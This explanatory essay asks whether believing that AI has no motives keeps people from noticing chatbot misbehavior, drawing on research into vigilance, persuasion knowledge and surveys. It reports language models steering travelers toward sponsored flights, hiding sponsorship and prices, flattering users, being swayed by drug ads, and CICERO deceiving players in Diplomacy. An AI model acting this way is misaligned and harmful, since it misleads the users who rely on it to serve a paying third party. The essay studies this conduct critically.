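# The belief that AI has no motives and whether it keeps people from noticing misbehavior

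## What it means to believe that AI has no motives

The motive-free belief is the belief that an AI system has no agenda. People who hold it think a chatbot such as ChatGPT may get things wrong but has no stake in which answer they accept. A motive is a standing reason to favor some outcome, and it may belong to the AI model or to whoever trains it, instructs it or pays to influence its recommendations. The belief matters because people ordinarily consider what a speaker stands to gain before they accept what they are told. Someone who thinks a chatbot stands to gain nothing may skip that step and fail to notice when it flatters them, promotes a product for money or misleads them. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and answering it requires distinguishing at least three meanings of "no agenda".

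### Three meanings of "no agenda"

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models, the kind of AI system that underlies chatbots, in the role of a booking site's chatbot. In the scenario, a traveler asked which flight to take on a given day, and two flights fit, one nearly twice as expensive as the other. The airline operating the expensive flight paid the site a commission on each ticket, and the site's standing instructions to the chatbot suggested favoring that airline. The researchers worded this as a suggestion so that a model could disregard it. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half of the time.

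Suppose the traveler takes the advice, reasoning that a computer program has no agenda. Having no agenda could mean the model has no intentions, so it doesn't want the traveler to spend more. It could mean the model's answers have no slant, that is, no systematic tilt toward any answer, product or person, whatever the cause. Or it could mean nobody is steering the model, so no company or person has arranged for it to favor one flight over the other.

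The traveler can be right that the model has no intentions and still be wrong about its recommendations. Even if the model only does arithmetic on fragments of words, it favors the airline that pays because the booking site wrote an instruction telling it to.

An attempt to steer an AI doesn't always slant its answers. In a test by Wu and colleagues, the site tried to steer Claude 4.5 Opus, a model from Anthropic, toward recommending the sponsored flight. When the model could reason at length before answering, it never recommended that flight to customers who seemed wealthy. Answers can also be slanted when nobody has tried to steer the AI. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes language models that repeat the old misconception that cracking one's knuckles leads to arthritis, which they absorbed from human writing.

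How true the belief is depends on the product. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads are labeled, kept separate from the answers and have no influence on them. A ChatGPT user who believes that no advertiser shaped an answer is relying on that promise, while a customer of the booking site who believes the same is mistaken. In both cases the belief is about a company's conduct, so knowing how language models work can't settle whether it is true.

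### How a slant gets into the answers

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The developer first trains the model on a vast body of writing, which already has its own norms, omissions and biases. People then score or compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kinds of answers they preferred more probable. This second stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

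*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues that training on raters' preferences changes the same internal numbers that store the model's knowledge and skills, so it doesn't just add a thin layer of manners to a neutral core, as many people imagine. Whatever the raters consistently prefer becomes part of the model. If they score pleasant answers slightly above accurate but unwelcome ones over thousands of comparisons, the model becomes more likely to give pleasant answers, even if nobody at the company wanted that. Other slants are deliberate. Lin cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which refuses politically sensitive questions or answers them with the party line. Some of that censorship comes from filters in the company's app and some from the model itself. When outside groups retrained the published model on uncensored answers, it refused less often and kept its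 reasoning ability.

The company or person who deploys a model, called the operator, can slant its answers after training has ended. Operators write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and the user normally doesn't see. The booking site's suggestion was part of such a prompt. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74% and 27%. Two customers could ask the same question and get opposite advice, and neither would see what the other was told.

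An advertisement can also sway a model that has no instruction to favor the product. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports on an experiment at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. The researchers gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, either alone or with a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the ad and in 47.6% with it. In four of the cases, the ad raised that share from 0% to 100%.

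The most disputed source of slant is a goal that a model picks up in training. Meta built an AI system called CICERO to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and tried to make it honest. Park and colleagues examined records of its games. In one, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues read this as the behavior of a system whose goal was to win. It is debatable whether "goal" is the right word. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, avoid the question by listing mechanisms. A model may produce text that looks persuasive or deceptive because its training data contained examples, because its developers rewarded such text, or because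 an instruction in the conversation calls for it.

### Sycophancy, commercial steering and deception

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant. For example, a model might call a weak business plan brilliant or repeat a user's political opinion in better prose. Because the answer is slanted toward the user's own view, a user who asks who gains from it seems to find nobody, unless they think of the company, which keeps a satisfied customer.

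Commercial steering means tilting a model's recommendations toward products that someone has paid to promote. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers would explore possible causes such as stress, habits and surroundings. One that depends on advertising would also consider whether the conversation offers a chance to sell something. This conflict is real, though Anthropic has an interest in the comparison because it competes with OpenAI and was explaining its objection to ads.

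Opportunities for such steering are growing. A survey cited in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found that 57% of users had gone to language models for information about products and services. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes how Google shows ads around the AI summaries in its search results and, in some markets, within them. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. These are chatbots that businesses sponsor and users reach by clicking an ad. More conversations now take place next to somebody's commercial interest, though none of this shows that the ordinary answers are slanted.

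A model can usually steer a customer without saying anything false. In the flight tests of Wu and colleagues, the models seldom lied about a flight's features. Some praised the sponsored option excessively (a rate of 96% for Grok 4.1) or left out prices that would have made it look bad. Many did not mention the sponsorship, with omission rates reaching 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 89% for GPT 5.1. A customer might check every sentence of such an answer and find nothing wrong. All these models have since had successors, so the percentages describe only one generation of systems.

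*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) explains that philosophers usually call something deception only if someone comes to believe something false and the deceiver has an intention or goal. The deceiver doesn't have to lie, since an athlete can deceive with a feint and a seller by leaving something out. An honest mistake that misleads people is not deception. On this definition, anyone who thinks that models have no intentions or goals must conclude that they cannot deceive, whatever they write, so the claim that AI does not deceive becomes true by definition.

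Park and colleagues define deception without requiring that a system literally intend, believe or want anything. Under their definition, a system deceives when its behavior systematically produces false beliefs in people because it is optimizing for something other than the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that an output can look deceitful when nothing deceitful produced it. Suppose a machine flips one coin to decide whether it will trade on inside information and another to decide whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it announces that it will make the trade and keep quiet, but nothing selected the silence for its effect on the user. Loading the coins would make this outcome more frequent without making the machine more deceitful. Similarly, when a person reads out a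 misleading script on instruction, the listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) also requires that a deceiver privately keep an accurate picture of the facts while conveying a false one, and says that researchers who cannot show this should be careful about calling a behavior deception.

Park and colleagues' definition already excludes coincidences such as the coins, because it requires the false beliefs to be connected to some outcome that the system's training or functioning promotes. Even loaded coins don't qualify, since the outcome doesn't affect how they land. The script reader is a better objection, but the practical reply is that false beliefs do harm no matter who devised the strategy. If a model is only playing roles, as some critics hold, people still need to know that it can take on deceptive ones. Shkolnikov concedes that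 the broad definition is useful for classifying risks, but denies that it explains why a model gave a particular answer. That seems right. A person deciding whether to believe a chatbot mainly needs to know whether its errors tend to favor somebody, and doesn't have to settle what goes on inside it.

Other definitions fall in between and turn intention into something a researcher can test. Jones and Bergen call deception strategic when a system can give true answers but selectively gives deceptive ones where rewards or instructions favor them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarizes a definition by Ward and colleagues that uses a counterfactual and makes no reference to consciousness. For example, a chatbot might hide the price of a sponsored ticket from a customer, who then buys it. If stating the price would have suited the chatbot's purposes equally well had the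 customer been certain to buy the ticket anyway, then the sale was the reason for hiding the price, and in this sense the chatbot caused the sale intentionally.

### Treating a system as a mechanism or as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will do what its makers built it to do. The owner of an alarm clock can predict that it will ring at the hour they set without knowing anything about circuits. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as if it had beliefs and goals, and works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and goals would do. People use this stance to predict what a dog will do when food is left unattended. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that people can adopt the intentional stance without committing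 to a view of what the thing really is.

Either stance can help the traveler anticipate problems with the booking chatbot. From the design stance, the traveler can expect a tool that a ticket seller set up to sell tickets to favor the ones that earn the seller most. But this works only if the traveler knows what the chatbot was designed to do. Someone who thinks it is a service for looking up fares will take the same stance and expect a neutral answer. From the intentional stance, the traveler treats the chatbot as a salesperson and expects it to be somewhat vague about prices and to push harder on customers with money. Wu and colleagues found both behaviors in some models.

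So a mechanistic view of AI is different from the belief that AI has no motives. A gambler can know that a slot machine has no intentions and still expect to lose.

Researchers are still studying how well the intentional stance works for language models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the half that concerns beliefs. They asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases, in three domains. For example, a model had to estimate the probability that a patient had kidney disease, decide whether to order a test, and accept or refuse bets at stated odds. The researchers inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weaker ones.

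That is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for the best models in decisions of this type. It is less help to someone worried about motives, who needs to know the model's goals. An observer can usually guess an animal's goals, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) lists feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating as reasonable guesses. The paper argues that a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, so many different combinations fit the same behavior. *AI and World Models* (2026) goes further and calls the stance itself a danger. It argues that people instinctively attribute beliefs and feelings to anything that can hold a conversation, and that they are simply wrong about language models.

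### The proposed chain and its rivals

Believing that an AI has no motives may lead to harm by making people less vigilant. Vigilance here means checking a source's competence and motives before accepting what it says. The hypothesis is that people who check less miss slanted or deceptive output, which then changes their beliefs or choices more than it would have if they had noticed the slant or deception.

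Any of these links could fail. Someone may be sure that the model has no intentions but stay vigilant because they distrust the company. Someone else may stop thinking about motives but keep checking facts, which would catch a false claim but miss most commercial steering. Noticing may not protect people either, since a customer can spot a promotion and still buy the product. Researchers therefore have to measure detection (correctly reporting that an output was slanted or deceptive) separately from influence (the change in what a person believes or chooses). *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which 61% of the participants in one chatbot condition picked a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected from random picking. That is a large influence, but the figure alone doesn't show what those participants believed about the chatbot or whether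 they noticed any steering.

Some researchers see a risk in the opposite tendency, which is to see a mind in the machine. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues study "banal deception", in which people form false beliefs although the machine has no ulterior motive. They attribute it partly to this tendency and recommend that users remind themselves how different language models are from people. If believing that AI has no motives does keep people from noticing misbehavior, that reminder could backfire with anyone who takes "it has no mind" to mean "it has no slant". Both accounts might hold, for different people or for different versions of the belief.

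People might also miss a slant for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about AI. One possibility is that fluent prose makes a slant harder to notice, because listeners tend to accept what they hear until something seems off, and a confident, well-organized answer gives them few signs that anything is. If fluency is the cause, people should miss just as much in equally polished text by a human author. Another possibility is that people who enjoy hearing that they are right have little reason to look further, and probably would not do so even if they knew all about the company's incentives. This would explain well why people miss sycophancy, but not why they miss advertising.

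Perhaps the most serious rival explanation for why users miss misbehavior is that they have nothing to compare the answer with. In the drug experiment that Shryock describes, the ad often shifted the models' choice among treatments that were all clinically appropriate, and in a sample of free-text answers the models mentioned the ad only 29.9% of the time. The researchers could see the effect because they had 258,559 answers, some with the ad and some without, whereas a patient sees a single answer that looks reasonable. Suspicion alone would not help that patient much. It might lower their trust in all of the chatbot's advice, including the good advice, without helping them identify the answers that the ad had changed.

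These explanations can all be true at once, and everyday observation cannot separate them, because in each case a person accepts a slanted answer. An experiment can isolate the effect of the belief by giving everyone the same answers and varying only what people believe about the motives behind them. Fluency, agreeableness and the lack of a comparison are then the same for every group, so any difference in how much the groups notice would have to come from the belief.

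## How suspicion of motives protects a listener

People's beliefs about an AI's motives can affect what they notice only if they use those beliefs when deciding what to accept. Psychologists have studied this mostly with human speakers, in two separate literatures. Research on epistemic vigilance is about how people avoid being misinformed by anyone, including friends and experts, while research on persuasion knowledge is about how consumers deal with people trying to sell them something.

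### Checking the speaker and the message

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) note in *Epistemic Vigilance* that listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect in the listener, which a falsehood sometimes does better than the truth. They argue that people would not benefit from listening if they had no way to sort good information from bad. They propose that humans evolved a set of mental mechanisms for doing this, which they call epistemic vigilance ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). They offer this evolutionary account as a hypothesis and a program for research.

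A listener judging a source has to consider whether the speaker knows the facts and whether the speaker means to share them. The answers vary with the topic and the occasion. In one of the paper's examples, a woman is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Children make such judgments early. Three-year-olds prefer kind informants, partly because of what others have told them about a person's character, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say false things.

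A listener judges a message by comparing it with what they already believe. Nobody can compare it with everything they know, so people use the few beliefs that came to mind while they were working out what the message meant. This makes the check easy but narrow. If a trusted friend says something that contradicts one of those beliefs, the listener has to give up either the belief or some of their trust in the friend. If nothing contradicts the message, the listener usually accepts it.

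Someone who believes AI has no motives has completed half of the check on the source before the conversation starts. They may have got it wrong even if the chatbot really wants nothing. According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable informant must intend to share genuine information. A speaker can fail that test through indifference as well as malice, because a source with no stake in what the listener concludes has no reason to be accurate, even if it has no reason to lie.

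People seem less likely to believe a statement automatically when it would matter to them if it were false. Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues suggested that people first believe what they hear and check it afterwards, if at all. Participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the researchers distracted them during the signal, participants tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to make an effort, because it didn't matter to them what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) used statements whose falsity would matter to a reader, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted them automatically.

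The paper compares vigilance to the way people walk through a crowd. People trust strangers not to bump into them, but they still casually watch where everyone is going and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly. On this account, a person can trust a chatbot while still watching it.

Watching for signs of lying helps little, though. People are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behavior, even with training and even when the liar is three years old. Knowing what a speaker stands to gain is more useful, because a convincing delivery doesn't change it.

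### What recognizing a sales pitch changes

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how consumers learn what marketers want and which tactics they use, and how they draw on this knowledge when someone tries to persuade them. Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a coat suits him. The customer may take this as a friendly opinion. Once he thinks of it as a sales technique, the remark undergoes what Friestad and Wright call a change of meaning, and he starts to judge the assistant as well as the coat. He may still think the technique is fair in a shop and buy the coat.

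A listener has to think of the motive before suspicion can protect them. According to *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of online notes on the field, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that whether people infer a persuader's motive depends on how easily the motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. A customer browsing for coats has attention to spare and can easily think of the salesperson's motive. Someone using a chatbot to finish some work is busy with the work, and nothing on the screen looks like a salesperson.

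Caution may not protect a listener when nothing hints at manipulation. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compares cautious people, who concentrate on avoiding losses, with people who concentrate on possible gains. The two groups rated brands alike when an advertiser's manipulative intent was obvious and when nothing pointed to it. Their ratings differed only when there were signs of manipulation that weren't obvious. The gain-seekers reacted much like the cautious group when the researchers made them suspicious beforehand.

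The meta-analysis *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021) reports that most studies have found that persuasion knowledge makes people resist more and think less well of what the marketer did, although the results vary considerably. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, combined 61 papers and found that disclosing sponsorship also made people think less well of the brand. But people can come to think less of every brand that advertises without getting better at telling which claims are misleading.

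### How far to discount interested advice

Knowing that an adviser profits from a recommendation doesn't tell a listener how much of it to disregard. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked this out for an ideal listener. In their model the speaker cares about a mixture of two rewards:

joint reward = λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

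The weight λ (lambda) represents the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for purely selfish to 1 for purely altruistic. The speaker is more likely to make statements that are likely to bring more joint reward. The listener reasons backward from a recommendation to estimate how good the product is, given the speaker's λ and reward. If a selfish speaker earns $1,000 from the recommendation, the money is enough to explain it even if the product is no good, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

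*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) reports two experiments in which people's judgments were close to the model's predictions. In one, 626 American adults imagined that a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner had recommended a credit card and would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. They rated how likely the card was to be better for them than other cards. Further scenarios involved house purchases and prescriptions. Larger bonuses made people believe the recommendation less, but this effect was weaker when the adviser cared about them. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.94 or higher in every scenario.

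A simpler rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from the adviser's benevolence, explained these ratings about as well as the model. So the researchers ran a second experiment with 555 people in which the listener shared the adviser's gain, for example by splitting the referral bonus. Larger bonuses then made people believe the recommendation more, as the model predicted, while the subtraction rule predicted the opposite. People evidently thought about what the payment implied and didn't just distrust anyone who was paid.

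The researchers told participants what every adviser stood to gain, which a chatbot user usually doesn't know. The experiments show that people use a known motive sensibly, but not whether they look for one themselves. The experiments also used only human advisers.

The adjustment can also be small. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guessing game by Watson and Morgan in which a player saw either another player's advice, which could be strategic, or that player's real answer, obtained by spying. People moved 34% of the way toward the advice and 37% of the way toward the spied answer.

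Suspicion can lead a listener to give a statement less weight and to notice what the speaker left out. Someone determined to persuade would normally present the best evidence available, so if that evidence is weak, the listener can infer that nothing stronger exists. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) explains how weak evidence may therefore push a suspicious listener toward the opposite conclusion.

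This kind of reasoning matters for commercial steering, in which the individual statements are mostly true. In a randomized experiment, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) found that falsehoods were no more persuasive than selective facts (*Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*), so a listener who checks each fact can still be misled. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of an investigator with drug-company funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. In their mathematical model, listeners who assumed that the speaker meant to inform them learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to persuade. Listeners who allowed for bias learned more slowly but got closer to the truth, even when the speaker only wanted to persuade them. The model assumes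 ideal reasoners. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), later work by Fang and colleagues found that real listeners fail to guard against some inferences that speakers can exploit.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows what it costs to rule out a motive completely. The numbers are invented for illustration.

A product is good with probability 0.5. A neutral adviser recommends 80% of good products and 20% of bad ones. A paid adviser recommends everything. The listener doesn't know which kind of adviser this is, and m is the probability they assign to its being paid. A good product then gets a recommendation with probability 0.8 + 0.2m, and a bad one with probability 0.2 + 0.8m. Since good and bad products are equally common, the listener who hears a recommendation should believe that the product is good with probability

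(0.8 + 0.2m) / (1 + m)

Suppose the adviser recommends three products that the listener knows to be bad. A paid adviser is certain to do this, while a neutral one does it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. The three recommendations therefore make the odds that the adviser is paid 125 times higher.

| Initial probability that the adviser is paid (m) | Belief in a product after one recommendation | m after three recommendations of bad products |
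|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.745 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

A listener who starts with a 1% suspicion that the adviser is paid believes in a recommended product almost as much as a fully trusting listener does (0.79 compared with 0.80). After three bad recommendations, the suspicious listener thinks the adviser is more likely paid than not. The fully trusting listener's suspicion started at zero and stays there after the same evidence, because any number multiplied by zero is zero. That listener has to attribute the bad recommendations to bad luck.

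Hardly anyone has literally zero suspicion, and in real life a listener who did could also conclude that the adviser is incompetent, which the example doesn't allow. Many chatbot users probably conclude something similar when they say that the model "makes things up". That would lower their trust in all its recommendations, but it wouldn't lead them to expect errors that favor a particular seller.

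### More suspicious or more discerning

A listener who flags more slanted answers may have become better at recognizing slant, or may just be flagging more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analyzing yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, separates the two. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) applies it to vigilance, where sensitivity is how well a person tells sound output from unsound, and the criterion is how suspicious something must seem before the person acts on it.

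In the simplest version, the listener forms an impression of how slanted each answer is. Impressions of sound answers and of slanted answers each follow a bell curve, with the same spread but a higher average for the slanted ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) uses the same version to study whether AI agents give in to users who are wrong.

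Take 100 answers, of which 20 are slanted, and three imaginary readers.

| Reader | Slanted answers flagged (of 20) | Sound answers flagged (of 80) | Sensitivity | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Ben | 10 | 17 | 0.80 | 37% |
| Clara | 10 | 4 | 1.64 | 71% |

Sensitivity is the difference between a listener's two flagging rates after each is converted to a position on the bell curve. Anna flags 20% of the slanted answers and 5% of the sound ones, which convert to −0.84 and −1.64, so her sensitivity is 0.80. Ben flags 50% and about 21%, which convert to 0 and −0.80, so his sensitivity is the same. He catches more than twice as many slanted answers as Anna because he flags more than three times as many answers overall. He is more suspicious than Anna, but only Clara is better than her at telling slanted answers from sound ones.

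Ben's policy can still be the right one. If a slanted answer about a medicine could do serious harm and checking takes a minute, catching six more slanted answers than Anna does is worth 13 more false alarms. If checking takes a lot of work, he may give up on the chatbot and lose the 80 sound answers too. An experiment that shows people only slanted answers cannot distinguish Ben from Clara.

What a person knows about a motive affects which of the two they become. Someone with only a vague idea that AI might be biased doubts every answer equally, as Ben does. A traveler who knows that one airline pays the booking site a commission knows which recommendation to doubt and in which direction it is likely to err, and that could raise sensitivity.

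Kubsch points out another difficulty in measuring vigilance. A questionnaire can't record a check that never happened, and asking people to evaluate an answer prompts them to check it, which ordinary use does not. Detection rates from tests that tell people to look for slant probably overstate how often they would notice it on their own.

### Whether AI gets past these checks

Everything so far concerns people listening to other people. Magnus argued in *On trusting chatbots* that the strategies people use to judge familiar sources don't carry over to chatbots. Two papers from 2026 develop this idea using the theory of vigilance.

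Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that chatbots may bypass vigilance without deceiving anyone. A vigilant listener looks for reasons to doubt a claim and provisionally accepts it if there are none. In a person, fluent speech on a difficult subject usually takes knowledge, and close attention to somebody's problem takes effort. A language model produces both with almost no effort. Maynard calls such traits "honest non-signals" because they are real but don't indicate what they would in a human.

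Apparent disinterest is another of these traits. People discount an advertiser's boasts because the advertiser visibly wants a sale. A chatbot has no visible commission and the conversation looks like help, so users may never apply their persuasion knowledge. Maynard adds that users often ask the chatbot itself to judge whether an argument is good or a source is reliable. Users may also miss sycophancy, because a model that became agreeable through training shows none of the calculation people look for in a flatterer.

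Kubsch reaches a similar position from science education. Developers train models toward what people prefer, and people prefer confident, well-ordered prose, so the prose looks trustworthy whether or not the content is right. Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks why a dropped ball bounces lower each time. A chatbot might reply that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work as the ball rises and so dissipates some of its energy. This is wrong, because the ball regains that energy on the way down and actually loses energy when it deforms against the floor. A student who knows some physics may sense that the answer doesn't quite fit but accept it anyway because the vocabulary is impressive. To catch the error, the student needs the habit of acting on doubt as well as some knowledge of physics.

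Both papers overstate the absence of interests behind an AI's answer. Kubsch writes that a model's answer has no communicator whose interests a reader could weigh, and Maynard treats the lack of self-interest as a real property of the system. That may be true of the model, but the booking site has an interest, and a traveler can weigh it. Maynard acknowledges in passing that the organizations deploying AI may have a stake, and leaves deliberate manipulation outside the hypothesis. When a company uses AI to steer customers, the usual cue for suspicion, an interest in the outcome, still exists, but it is easier to overlook because it belongs to a company the user isn't talking to.

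Hugo Mercier, a co-author of the 2010 paper on vigilance, poses the strongest challenge to the whole argument. In Maynard's summary, Mercier (2020) documented that attempts at mass persuasion typically fail and that people are skeptical of new claims, especially ones that conflict with their beliefs or come from unfamiliar sources. *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026) adds more recent support, reporting on four large experiments in which true messages persuaded people more than false ones. A *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that people are less gullible than they are reputed to be, but doubts that their vigilance makes deception rare.

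Kubsch answers that Mercier is right about human speakers, who lose reputation when their confidence proves misplaced. A model's confident tone carries no such risk, so it gives the listener less information. This is a good reply about judging the source, but it doesn't affect the check on content, which works the same way whoever is speaking. Kubsch agrees that this check still operates. People should therefore remain fairly hard to fool when a chatbot contradicts something they know. They have much less protection when it recommends one of two unfamiliar flights or praises their business plan, because flattery agrees with what they already think.

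The supporting evidence is uneven. It is well established that fluent statements seem truer and that training on human preferences produces sycophancy. The claim that these effects lower vigilance is theoretical, and Maynard says nobody has tested it directly. He cites a study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), with nearly 77,000 participants, in which messages written by AI changed attitudes more than messages written by people. But that study measured influence over a short period, and a message can be influential because its arguments are good. Kubsch likewise describes vigilance as untested when the AI is confident and wrong, which is where it matters most. Maynard also suggests that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, but he acknowledges that this is speculation.

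Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, yet the models persuaded them just as much in everyday moral dilemmas. This counts somewhat against the idea that people let their guard down because a chatbot seems trustworthy. Either the participants didn't act on their lower trust in the models when deciding whether to change their minds, or the models' reasons convinced them on their merits. The experiments Maynard proposes include a direct test, which would give people identical flattery from an AI and from a human and compare how often they notice it.

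Maynard also expects the effect to weaken when users have been warned, know the subject well, compare sources or repeatedly see the AI make mistakes. People learned to distrust advertising, and they may learn to distrust chatbots in the same way. As in the worked example, though, they have to find out that the advice was bad, and a traveler who buys the more expensive flight and lands on time has no reason to suspect that it was.

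## What people say AI systems want

In the worked example, only a listener who began with some suspicion, even if slight, could learn from bad advice. Surveys give a rough idea of how many people begin with no suspicion of chatbots, but most of the relevant polls cover related questions, such as whether AI is conscious or whether people trust the companies that make it.

### Whether an assistant has intentions

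In a survey from September 3 to 8, 2025, the American polling company Verasight asked people to what extent they believed that their main AI assistant "has intentions". Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports that 47% said it probably or definitely does not, 37% said it probably or definitely does, and 16% were not sure.

Verasight presents these as the views of Americans, but only 353 of the survey's 1,519 adults answered the question, and they were probably not a cross-section of the public. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI for mental health feel little attachment* covers another question from the same survey, also with 353 respondents, and describes them as adults who have used AI for mental health or emotional support. That group made up 22% of the full sample, according to Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health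 support*, which is close to the 23% who answered this question. If these are the same people, the 47% comes only from people who have used AI for support, and their views of it may differ from those of other users.

The sample is also small. The margin of error is 6.8 points on each figure and, by a rough calculation, 12 points on the difference between the 47% and the 37%. That difference is only 10 points, so the survey can't establish which view was more common.

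People may also have meant different things by their answers. Someone might say that an assistant has intentions because they think it intends to help them, which would make them less wary. Someone else might say that software can't intend anything and still expect the company to use it to sell them things. The question covers only the model's intentions, not whether the model's answers are slanted or whether anyone is steering them, so 47% is not the share of people who hold every version of the belief that AI has no motives, nor is 37% the share who are on their guard.

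### How much mind people see in AI

Psychologists who study how people perceive minds usually distinguish agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes feeling pain and pleasure. Agency is closer to having a motive, because anything that plans presumably has a goal.

At the end of an experiment with 199 Americans recruited online as mock jurors, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked participants four questions about the AI systems they use in daily life, two about agency and two about experience. Participants answered by moving a slider. On both experience questions, 66% chose zero.

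That seems to contradict the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?*, which reports that two-thirds of people surveyed thought tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness and could have experiences such as feelings and memories. The two studies asked different people, but the wording could explain much of the gap. "Some degree" of consciousness includes everyone who takes the idea even a little seriously, and a person can think that a chatbot has memories without thinking that it feels pain.

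The mock jurors' answers about agency were less consistent with one another than their answers about experience. On a scale where 1 means the two questions measure the same thing perfectly, the pair about experience scored 0.92 and the pair about agency 0.60. People who thought AI could plan didn't always think it had self-control. This is reasonable, since a chatbot can write a detailed itinerary without seeming able to restrain itself. But it means a single score for how much agency people see in AI combines abilities that they distinguish.

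These ratings also had little relation to how people judged an AI system in a particular case. Each juror had read two stories in which generative AI contributed to some harm, such as the loss of a business's data, and had divided the fault among the people, the company and the AI system. Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks, 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The fault they gave it had a correlation of only 0.12 with the agency they saw in the AI they use, and 0.11 with the experience they saw in it. Neither correlation was clearly different from zero. Measuring each trait with two questions is crude and would weaken any correlation, but Nguyen and colleagues could rule out even a moderate one between these scores.

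What people say AI wants also depends on which AI they have in mind, such as ChatGPT or *The Terminator*. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Ladak and colleagues showing that people see different amounts of mind in different AI systems. A pollster who asks only about "AI" leaves the choice of system to the respondent. Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults for the first type of AI that came to mind (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Chatbots came first for 29%, robots and science fiction for 8%, and images or videos for 7%.

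### What people think the companies want

Most Americans do see motives in the companies that make AI. In a poll of May 13 to 15, 2026, CBS News (2026) asked whether AI companies and developers were encouraging AI's use for each of four purposes. Of those polled, 78% said the companies were doing so to "give themselves more power," 78% to replace human workers, 71% to make scientific and medical advances, and 68% to make people's tasks easier. Many people must therefore think the companies have both selfish and public-spirited reasons.

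ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports a CNN poll published in June 2026 in which 69% said they trusted AI companies only "a little" or "not at all" to act in their users' best interests. The interviews probably took place from May 7 to 31, the dates the health research organization KFF (2026) gives for a poll that shared a questionnaire with CNN's.

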